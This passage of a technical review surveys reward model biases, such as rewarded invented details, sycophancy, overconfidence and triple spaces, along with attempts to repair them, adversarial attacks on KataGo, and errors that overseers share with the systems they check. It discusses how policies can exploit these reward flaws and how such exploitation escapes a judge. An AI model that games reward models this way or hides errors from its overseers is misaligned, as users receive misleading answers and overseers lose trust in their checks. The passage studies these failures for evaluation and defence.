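Researchers have often started from a list of biases they already suspect. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses seven attributes, chosen because earlier work had shown that features like length, formatting and confidence can sway reward models. These known biases still deserve attention, because Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But a list can't include a bias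 that nobody has thought of, so in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the attributes as well as test them.

### When an attribute counts as a bias

An attribute here is a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". To measure its effect, Wang and colleagues use counterfactual pairs. Each pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute. They then calculate two averages over many prompts and pairs:

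$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big], \qquad J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[j(x, y_{A=1}, y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{A=1}$ the version with attribute $A$, $y_{A=0}$ the version without it, and $r$ the reward model's score. A judge compares the two versions, and $j$ is 1 if it prefers the one with the attribute, 0.5 if it calls a tie, and 0 otherwise. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that adding it raises the score on average but the judge prefers the version without it more often than the version with it.

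Both conditions concern averages, so an attribute can meet them even if the reward model and the judge never disagree. Suppose an attribute raises the reward model's score by 10 points in four of ten pairs and lowers it by 1 point in the other six, and the judge prefers the version with the attribute only in those four. The average change is +3.4 and the judge's win rate is 0.4, so the attribute counts as a bias even though the reward model and the judge rank every pair the same way. This could be a problem for win rates near 0.4, but it can hardly explain a win rate of 0.02.

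Finding a bias also doesn't always mean finding a confident error. $R(A)$ measures how much an attribute adds to a score, and an answer that gains 2 points may still score too low for any search to select it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing ordinary answers with and without an attribute would be simpler, but other differences between the two groups would distort the result. If answers with lists also tend to be longer, the comparison can't separate the effect of lists from that of length.

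Wang and colleagues instead ask a language model to add the attribute to an existing answer and change nothing else. They instruct it to leave even mistakes and harmful content as they are. In the final tests, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each from a different company, rewrite the answers separately. If only one model's rewrites raise the score, the cause may be some other change that model tends to make.

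GPT-5 mini rated a sample of pairs for how cleanly they isolated the attribute, and at least 95% of each rewriter's sampled pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10. This is weaker evidence than it looks because GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had already shown how a small unwanted change can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model gave lower scores to reviews that began with a vowel. Their solution is to rewrite the review again so that it begins with a vowel, then compare the two rewrites. Here the second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared.

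Wang and colleagues' definition allows rewriting both versions, but to save money they mostly compared a rewritten answer with the untouched original. Many originals came from small models, so a stronger rewriter could have polished the text while adding the attribute. Using three rewriters would not help if all three polish in the same way. Still, polishing should raise scores for every type of prompt, whereas at least one attribute they found sharply lowers scores for some types.

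### The search loop

The search runs separately on 20 handwritten topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for a how-to guide. For each topic, one language model invents concrete situations and another writes prompts for them. Separate topics are useful because a reward model's biases can depend on the request. In an early check, the audited reward model favoured bold text across a broad mix of prompts, but favoured lists only when users wanted a how-to guide.

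The loop then works as follows.

1. **Propose.** Six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers. A language model sees several answers to one prompt with their scores and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The program reverses the scores it shows, so that the model believes it is describing bad answers and leans towards undesirable attributes. After merging similar suggestions, the program keeps 64.
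2. **Measure.** GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to a batch of answers. The program calculates $R(A)$ and drops some of the attributes that lower the score, then has the judge compare the remaining pairs and drops some of those the judge likes.
3. **Select.** Sixteen attributes survive. The program prefers those on or near the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other attribute has both a higher $R(A)$ and a lower $J(A)$.
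4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor. The survivors and their variations go back to the measuring step.

After five rounds of measurement, the program has tested 320 attributes per topic and keeps up to 10. These go through a stricter test on new prompts with all three rewriters. The researchers also remove duplicates and keep only the attributes they consider undesirable.

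To find out whether the repeated mutation helps, Wang and colleagues also tested 320 attributes in a single round, and in three rounds with eight variations per survivor. Five rounds worked best and one round worst. They don't treat this ranking as settled, because they ran each version once and only six topics produced results to compare.

### From a typo to triple spaces

The strangest find came from prompts that ask for the assistant's opinion on political events or figures. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and a proposal about typos started this chain:

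| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes weren't biases, because the reward model penalised them too. They probably survived the search because the judge penalised few other attributes as heavily. A search that kept only attributes the reward model already rewarded would have dropped the typos immediately and never reached the spaces.

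The scores in the table come from small batches of training prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On the test prompts, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter, and the judge's win rate was 0.02 for all three rewriters.

Wang and colleagues then tried triple spaces on the other topics. The reward rose by 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory and by 2.31 when they asked about the assistant's consciousness. It fell by 2.20 for Python debugging and by 3.68 for workplace emails. The average change over all 20 topics was only +0.07, so a search on a general mix of prompts would probably have missed this bias.

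### Ten confirmed biases in a top-ranked model

The audited reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same Llama-based model that gave TOMPA's meaningless strings such high scores. At the time of the search, it led RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most of them the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The Skywork model scored 84.1% overall.

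The search ended with 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On unseen test prompts, 10 of the candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The ranges in the table cover the three rewriters, and the last column gives the share of sampled answers that had the attribute before rewriting.

| Attribute added | Type of prompt | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Already present |
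|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a named official or agency, without a source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.6% |
| Short explanations of terms in brackets | The assistant's consciousness | +1.47 to +2.16 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 5.5% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The assistant's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Opening claim to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16 to +1.33 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.4% |
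| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy beliefs | +0.24 to +1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 33.1% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy beliefs | +2.46 to +3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 6.0% |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy beliefs | −0.17 to +2.08 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 16.5% |
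| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Help with unethical acts | +0.58 to +2.07 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 0.0% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Help with unethical acts | +0.12 to +1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 5.5% |

An attribute passed if at least two of the three rewriters showed the effect, but the test applied this rule separately to the reward model and the judge, so two of the ten attributes have weak support. For the attribute of encouraging evidence gathering, the reward rose with GPT-5 mini's and Claude's rewrites, while the judge disfavored GPT-5 mini's and Grok's. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites met both conditions. The attribute about getting caught has the same problem.

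The unsourced quotations led Wang and colleagues to suspect that the reward model favoured invented details in general. In one example, a model was asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly allowed players on different machines to play together. It answered that it couldn't verify this, but the rewritten answer added that the game's developer had stated "No crossplay changes." Wang and colleagues wrote the broader attribute themselves and tested it in the same way. Adding subtly false details about a fictitious event raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, and the judge's win rate was 0.156. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 points means that the reward model predicts people will prefer the version with invented details about 93% of the time.

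The same model had scored 84.6% on the factuality section of RewardBench 2. The results are compatible because the benchmark always includes an accurate answer to choose, whereas these prompts ask about events that never happened, so an honest answer can say little. RewardBench 2 is a fixed test, so finding biases elsewhere doesn't change a model's score. *Skill-RM* (2026), published four months after the bias search, still lists the Skywork model at 84.1%.

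### Would people agree with the judge?

The only judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for an overseer. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and shares broad human values. They printed pairs for five of the attributes so that readers could check the judge's verdicts, but did not measure how often people agreed with them. That agreement is worth measuring, because people and a judging model disagreed widely in one of the Adv-RM experiments.

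Most people would probably agree that several of the attributes are undesirable. Few people want triple spaces, and a chatbot that claims to learn continuously from its conversations is usually wrong. Other attributes are debatable. Suggesting a mental health professional to someone in distress is arguably good behaviour, yet it is one of the ten confirmed biases and has the largest reward increase among them.

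The prompts partly explain the judge's objection. Users asked about chemtrails, a stolen election and whether the rapper Tupac Shakur was still alive. None of the printed examples shows anyone in distress, so a user could find the suggestion the rewriters added irrelevant or condescending. The verdict may well be right for these prompts, but the description leaves out the context it depends on. A developer who trained the reward model to mark down every such suggestion could make it worse at judging answers to people who do need help.

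The explanations in brackets are more a matter of taste. One rewritten answer says the assistant has no "memory (persistent recall)" of past conversations, which is clumsy but harmless, and some readers might like such explanations. The judge preferred the versions with them in only 26% to 39% of pairs.

### Planting biases to test the search

The search found no biases in 13 of the 20 topics, either because the reward model had none there or because the search missed them. To test whether the search misses biases, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three features that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening like "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. They used one copy of the reward model as usual and another as the judge. When an answer had the feature, they raised its score from the first copy and lowered its score from the second by the same amount. They also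 added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of everything else in the text.

The proposing model could often name the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Its success depended more on how common the feature was in the sampled answers than on the amount of noise, and was highest when the feature was neither rare nor present in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably did not miss any obvious and widespread bias.

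The test had only 10 trials per setting, too few to support exact success rates. For example, 8 successes in 10 would be consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The test also covered only the proposing step and not the later mutations, which could find features that no sampled answer contains. On the other hand, all three planted features are familiar habits of chatbots. A language model might suggest them with hardly any evidence, which would explain why noise made so little difference. A less familiar bias would probably be harder to propose.

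The triple spaces give a rough check of how well the whole search finds a real bias. They clearly raised the reward in 11 of the 20 topics, but the list of candidates includes them for only one. Removing duplicates by hand may have hidden some repeats. More likely, the search found this bias only where a stray typo had started the chain, and missed it for conspiracy theories and consciousness, where it was stronger.

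### Estimating how many errors remain

Two standard statistical methods can estimate what a test has missed. For the first, suppose a tester checks 300 random answers from a policy and finds no confident errors. If the true rate of such errors is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. More generally, finding no failures in $n$ random cases puts the rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases.

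A rate of 0.5%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidate outputs, would still pass the check 22% of the time. The bound also holds only for the distribution the answers came from, and training changes that distribution. Suppose 0.1% of the policy's answers contain an error that adds 3 undeserved points to the score. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy makes these answers about 400 times as likely relative to the others, so they become about 29% of the trained policy's answers.

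The cases must also be a random sample, so the failed attacks at the end of an Adv-RM search don't bound the error rate.

The second method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a new catch have marks. Suppose one search finds 12 biases, a second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's biases. If it also found half of all the biases there are, its 10 imply a total of 20:

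$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of biases that each search found, and $m$ is the number that both found. The two lists contain 16 different biases, so about 4 remain unfound.

This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, so that finding a bias in one doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. In practice, some biases are easy for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a reward model has 10 obvious biases, which a search has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, which it has a 15% chance of finding. Two such searches find about 11 biases each and share about 7, which gives an estimate of about 18 instead of 30. The estimate is too high when the searches look mainly at different things, such as formatting and factual claims, because they share few finds.

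When the counts are small, a single case can noticeably change the estimate. With 5 shared biases instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be 17. A tester also has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same bias. For example, unsourced quotations and invented details could count as one bias or two.

Nobody can yet apply the method properly to the Skywork model, because the method needs a second, different search of that model. Wang and colleagues ran three versions of their search, but these had too much in common, including the topics and the judge, to count as different searches. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later method that also states biases in words, examined another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. It used 50 pairs of responses to find six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

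Neither method counts errors that the judge misses. In the random check, an answer counts as a failure only if the judge rejects it. If the judge rates confident false claims as highly as the reward model does, 300 answers full of them could pass, and the calculation would still give a rate below 1%. In both searches, an attribute that the judge prefers has a win rate above 0.5, so the program drops it as harmless. The counts would be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate 20, whether the reward model had no such biases or 50. The manual check can't recover these biases, because people review only the attributes that the judge has already rejected.

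### Whether a policy would learn these biases

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy trained on the reward model may never learn the biases they found, because some of the text is very unlike anything the starting model would write. Reber and colleagues likewise say it is unclear how a reward model's response to an attribute carries over to a policy trained on that model. Wang and colleagues' bias search included no policy training and covered only one reward model.

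The share of answers that already have an attribute gives some idea of the risk. About 10% of the sampled answers on consciousness claimed to learn continuously. If that claim adds 0.8 points and nothing else differs, the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the share to about 36%. If triple spaces occur in one answer in 10,000 and add 1.2 points, the same calculation raises their share to about one in 900, and a real training run might never sample such an answer. The sampled answers came from six different models, so a developer would have to measure these shares again for their own policy. Even so, fixing the false claim about learning looks more urgent than fixing the more surprising bias toward triple spaces.

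## What happens to the blind spot after a repair

If a developer retrains a reward model to stop rewarding false claims about learning and then reruns the old test, the model will usually pass. It may now judge such answers correctly, it may only have learned to handle those particular cases, or the error may have moved to another attribute. Rerunning the old cases can't show which happened, because the developer trained the model on them. Repairs to language reward models and to a Go program have failed in the last two ways.

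### Old biases in new reward models

Developers have long known that reward models can favour long answers, and some have curated their training data to remove this preference. Fein and colleagues checked the result in five reward models. Four were recent, including the Skywork model that rewarded triple spaces, and the fifth was an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

For each school maths problem in a set, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, one concise (about 171 words) and one wordy (about 477). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did worse in that case, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer to the long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the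 curated data, though they compared different models and so couldn't isolate the cause. Testing only for a preference for long answers would have missed the opposite fault.

Other biases persisted in their usual direction. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. To measure sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

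Fein and colleagues also reported two biases that they believe are new findings for reward models. All five reward models favoured some positions in a list of answer options over others. Scores also correlated with how much a response resembled one language model's writing rather than that of other models. These correlations averaged about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

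Some of the biases were easy to reduce without retraining. To correct the bias against hedging, for example, the researchers averaged the reward model's internal representations of hedged answers and direct answers separately. They treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that encodes hedging, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. Similar corrections reduced the length and position biases. Together, the three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

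### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

A correction can remove its target and still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the same Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed.

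| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the decline.

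Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution: correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards another attribute that the reward model favours. Here that attribute was confidence. Hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident wording higher. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

The experiment is stronger evidence of the harm than of its explanation. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 0.04. The length penalty was also heavy. At the strongest setting, cutting 34 tokens raised the reward by 2.7 points, slightly more than the Skywork model's average bonus for invented details. A penalty that large might have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by leaving the policy less room to work out an answer. The result also comes from one small policy and one reward model.

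### How removing one bias can strengthen another

The formula for the optimal policy shows why substitution can happen. Suppose the score is the sum of a length term and a confidence term with weights $g_L$ and $g_C$. Among the starting model's answers, both attributes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. With $\beta$ at 1, training shifts the average length and confidence by

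$$\Delta_L = g_L + \rho\, g_C, \qquad \Delta_C = g_C + \rho\, g_L$$

Suppose both weights are 1 and longer answers tend to hedge more, so that $\rho$ is −0.5. Average length and average confidence then both rise by 0.5. If the developer removes the length term, average length falls to 0.5 below its starting value, and average confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5. The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but the length term had been holding confidence down by rewarding long, hedged answers.

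The same correction could be harmless with a different starting model. For example, if $\rho$ is +0.5, removing the length term reduces the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss this difference. They constructed four starting policies for which the reward model, the correction and every result on the fixed set were identical. After training, the correction succeeded cleanly with the first policy, succeeded but also shifted a second bias with the second, caused a harmful substitution with the third, and overcorrected with the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every response in the fixed set wouldn't have helped, so a developer has to examine what the policy produces after optimisation.

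Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though in two cases the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. One of those two methods, from Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five reward models. Twelve other works measured an improvement in the policy's outputs but didn't report enough about other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure how the correction changed the quality of those outputs.

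The other retested method was a published correction that estimates how scores vary with length and removes the trend. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-$n$ selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original.

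### What BiasReducer claims to solve

*BiasReducer*, published in September 2026, corrects several biases together and chooses the corrections separately for each new dataset. It edits only the reward model's last layer, which multiplies the internal representation of a response by a list of weights, $w$, to produce the score. For each of its seven attributes, the method finds the direction $C_a$ in which the representation varies with the attribute, then reduces the weights along it:

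$$w' = w - s\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a$$

The strength $s$ sets how much to remove, and when $s = 1$, the score no longer depends on that direction. (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) For a new set of responses, the method ranks attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits.

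Choosing the edits requires no human preferences for the new responses. A sample of 100 gave the same choice as the full set in 89% of trials, so a developer could repeat the selection using small samples as a policy's answers change, but could choose only from the same seven attributes.

The main evidence is that the edits made five reward models more accurate, on average, at picking the better of two responses. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, two tests of susceptibility to bias. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on a set of pairs in which style conflicts with human preference. Guessing would give 50%, so the edits removed a strong bias towards the wrong answer but left average accuracy on these pairs at about chance.

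*BiasReducer* also reports training two small chat models against the original and edited versions of one reward model. Training against the original lengthened the answers of one chat model, Qwen3-4B, from 274 to 331 words, while training against the edited version lengthened them only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found both chat models less sycophantic when trained against the edited version. It rated the quality of Qwen3-4B's answers slightly higher and the other chat model's about the same.

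This is the right place to look for substitution, and better evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs. But the main results for trained policies don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that got worse under the length penalty. *BiasReducer* therefore supports its claim to reduce verbosity and sycophancy in this setting, but doesn't show whether the policies learned to sound more confident instead.

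### A weak player that beat KataGo

Judging a repair to a language reward model usually requires a person or another model, and either may be wrong. In Go, the rules determine who won. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, contains a neural network that estimates its chance of winning from any position. This network is a learned system whose estimates can be checked against game results determined by the rules. If it rates a position as almost certainly won and KataGo then loses from there, that is strong evidence of a confident error.

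In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to find such positions. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

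The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. When they looked for weaknesses again in the repaired program, they found a more serious one.

The new adversary builds a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then encircles KataGo's surrounding stones and captures them. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones. KataGo's network typically predicted victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

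KataGo's strength depends partly on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary, because it had learned to exploit one weakness rather than to play Go well. A human expert who studied the adversary's games could beat KataGo in the same way.

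### What retraining on the lost games fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include practice games that started from positions typical of the attack. These made up only 0.08% of the practice games, but they were enough to defeat the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network playing with 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The new attack was a slightly different version of the old one.

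Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They wanted to know whether the weakness arose because a convolutional network processes the board through small neighbouring patches.

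| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further training of an earlier adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from both attacks above added | Further training of an earlier adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
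| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Further training of the original adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences worked much better against existing attacks than against new ones. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary, usually losing only a few percent of games. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost 78% to a retrained adversary, even with far more search.

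Most of the new attacks still relied on encircling a ring of stones, but varied the ring's size and position, or the stones inside it. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on one variation did not protect it well against others. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular patterns but not the general principle behind them.

The defenses gave some protection. New attacks generally took more computing power to find than attacks on the undefended program, and the separate adversary nearly always lost once KataGo searched more deeply.

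*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later design that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced an existing adversary's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. This is a substantial improvement, but the vision transformer's results show why success against an existing adversary can be weak evidence of success against a new one. These experiments all used programs from 2022 to 2024, so the win rates don't describe current versions of KataGo.

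### Renewing the test after each repair

The strongest evidence supports repeating the search against every new version. In Go, new searches found serious failures in programs that had almost stopped losing to the old adversaries. The third round of Adversarial NLI found errors that training on the first two rounds had not fixed. For a reward model, the repeated search should include outputs from a policy optimised against the repaired version. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Even then, a good result rules out substitution only among the measured attributes.

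Developers should also keep the old cases as regression tests, which check that a fixed fault has not returned, though the evidence for this is weaker. Through nine rounds, KataGo could still beat earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues think this was because its training data still included games from every earlier round, but they didn't remove those games to see whether the weaknesses came back. Because the length bias reversed, regression tests should also cover the opposite error. Each case with a long wrong answer and a short right one should be paired with a case where the lengths are reversed.

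The developer should keep some findings out of the training data to check whether a repair extends beyond the cases used to make it. If a search finds 200 errors of ten kinds and the developer holds out four of each kind, the repaired model will have trained on errors similar to every test case. Holding out two whole kinds is a harder and more informative test. Results from Go support this indirectly, because success against familiar versions of the attack did not predict success against new ones. The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately served a similar purpose, because its games were not used to improve KataGo.

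Held-out errors can also disappear by chance. The developer selected them because the old version got them wrong, and almost any retraining would change some of the answers. A control model, retrained without the new findings, shows how many would have disappeared anyway. If it gets 10 of 40 held-out cases right and the repaired model gets 22, the repair accounts for about 12. Once the developer has used the held-out cases to choose between several repairs, they are no longer an independent check and need replacing.

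There is some direct evidence for varying the generator. The adversary that made KataGo give away stones found a completely different weakness than the original adversary did. Tseng and colleagues had started it from an early version of the original to encourage exploration. But starting from an early version doesn't guarantee variety, since the separate adversary in the table began from the same one and still learned an encircling attack.

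Relying on one generator can also make a repair look better than it is. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly against the version of KataGo it was training against, but the last adversary in the series beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A developer who stopped after one of those three rounds, as the Adv-RM team did when their attack stopped working, might have concluded that KataGo was safe.

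Finally, the developer can record the cost of finding each confirmed error, including the search and the verdicts. If a search costs $2,000 and people check 500 candidates at $2 each, 50 confirmed errors cost $60 each. If the same effort finds only 10 errors after a repair, the cost rises to $300 each. This is more informative than reporting only whether a search succeeded, and it helps with budgeting, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as retraining KataGo in the nine-round experiment.

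The computing power needed to attack different versions can only be compared if the standard for success stays the same. Against KataGo after nine rounds, the separate adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4% even after about 1,400 GPU-days. Attacks on the deeper-searching program were still feasible, since the last adversary in the series won 42% of games at 65,536 visits with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defended program.

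## Errors that the overseer shares with the system

In the Go experiments, the rules determined who had won, so the researchers could tell whenever KataGo lost. Most chatbot answers can't be checked against rules like these, so a tester counts a confident error only when the overseer disagrees with the system's high score. If the overseer also rates a bad output highly, the tester counts it as a good one.

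### What a perfect search leaves behind

Suppose a reward model gives top scores to 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, and a perfect search finds all of them. The overseer accepts all the good outputs, rejects 70 of the bad ones and accepts the other 30, perhaps because they contain false claims that sound right. The developer adds the 70 rejected outputs to the training data as bad examples, and all 70 scores fall. When the tester searches again, the overseer accepts every output, so the probe finds no errors even though the 30 remaining bad outputs still get top scores.

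| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring outputs | 1,000 | 930 |
| Bad outputs among them | 100 (10%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Bad outputs that the overseer rejects | 70 (7%) | 0 (0%) |

The repair was worth doing because it removed 70% of the bad outputs. But the overseer labelled the remaining 30% as good, so retraining on those labels reinforces their high scores.

Suppose the starting model produces all 930 outputs equally often, and the false claims end up scoring 1 point higher than the good outputs. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy makes each false claim about seven times as likely as each good output. False claims then make up about 20% of the policy's outputs, twice the share of bad outputs before the repair, and the overseer still rejects none of them.

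Searching harder doesn't expose errors that the overseer shares with the reward model, because the same overseer judges every output the search finds. The overseer can also wrongly reject a good output. The tester then records an error that the reward model didn't make, and the repair trains the reward model to repeat the overseer's mistake.

### How a mild preference grows

Even small mistakes by overseers can matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when labelers slightly favour answers that agree with the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human choices.

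Consider a prompt that implies a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the belief, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the same average over the answers that don't agree. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\Delta = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under weak optimisation, this happens when agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, the exponent gives the highest scores most of the weight, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$.

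For example, suppose labelers choose an answer that agrees with the user over an otherwise equal answer that corrects the user 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of 0.2. If 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and nothing else affects the scores, training raises that share to 39% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and to 76% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Because the reward model predicts the labelers perfectly, a probe that relies on their verdicts will not detect an error.

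The factor $p(1-p)$ limits the effect when the starting model rarely agrees with false beliefs. If 1% of its answers agree with such beliefs, the share rises to just 7% even when $\beta$ is 0.1.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. The penalty can work well for this bias, but the developer must first know that agreement is the problem.

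### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

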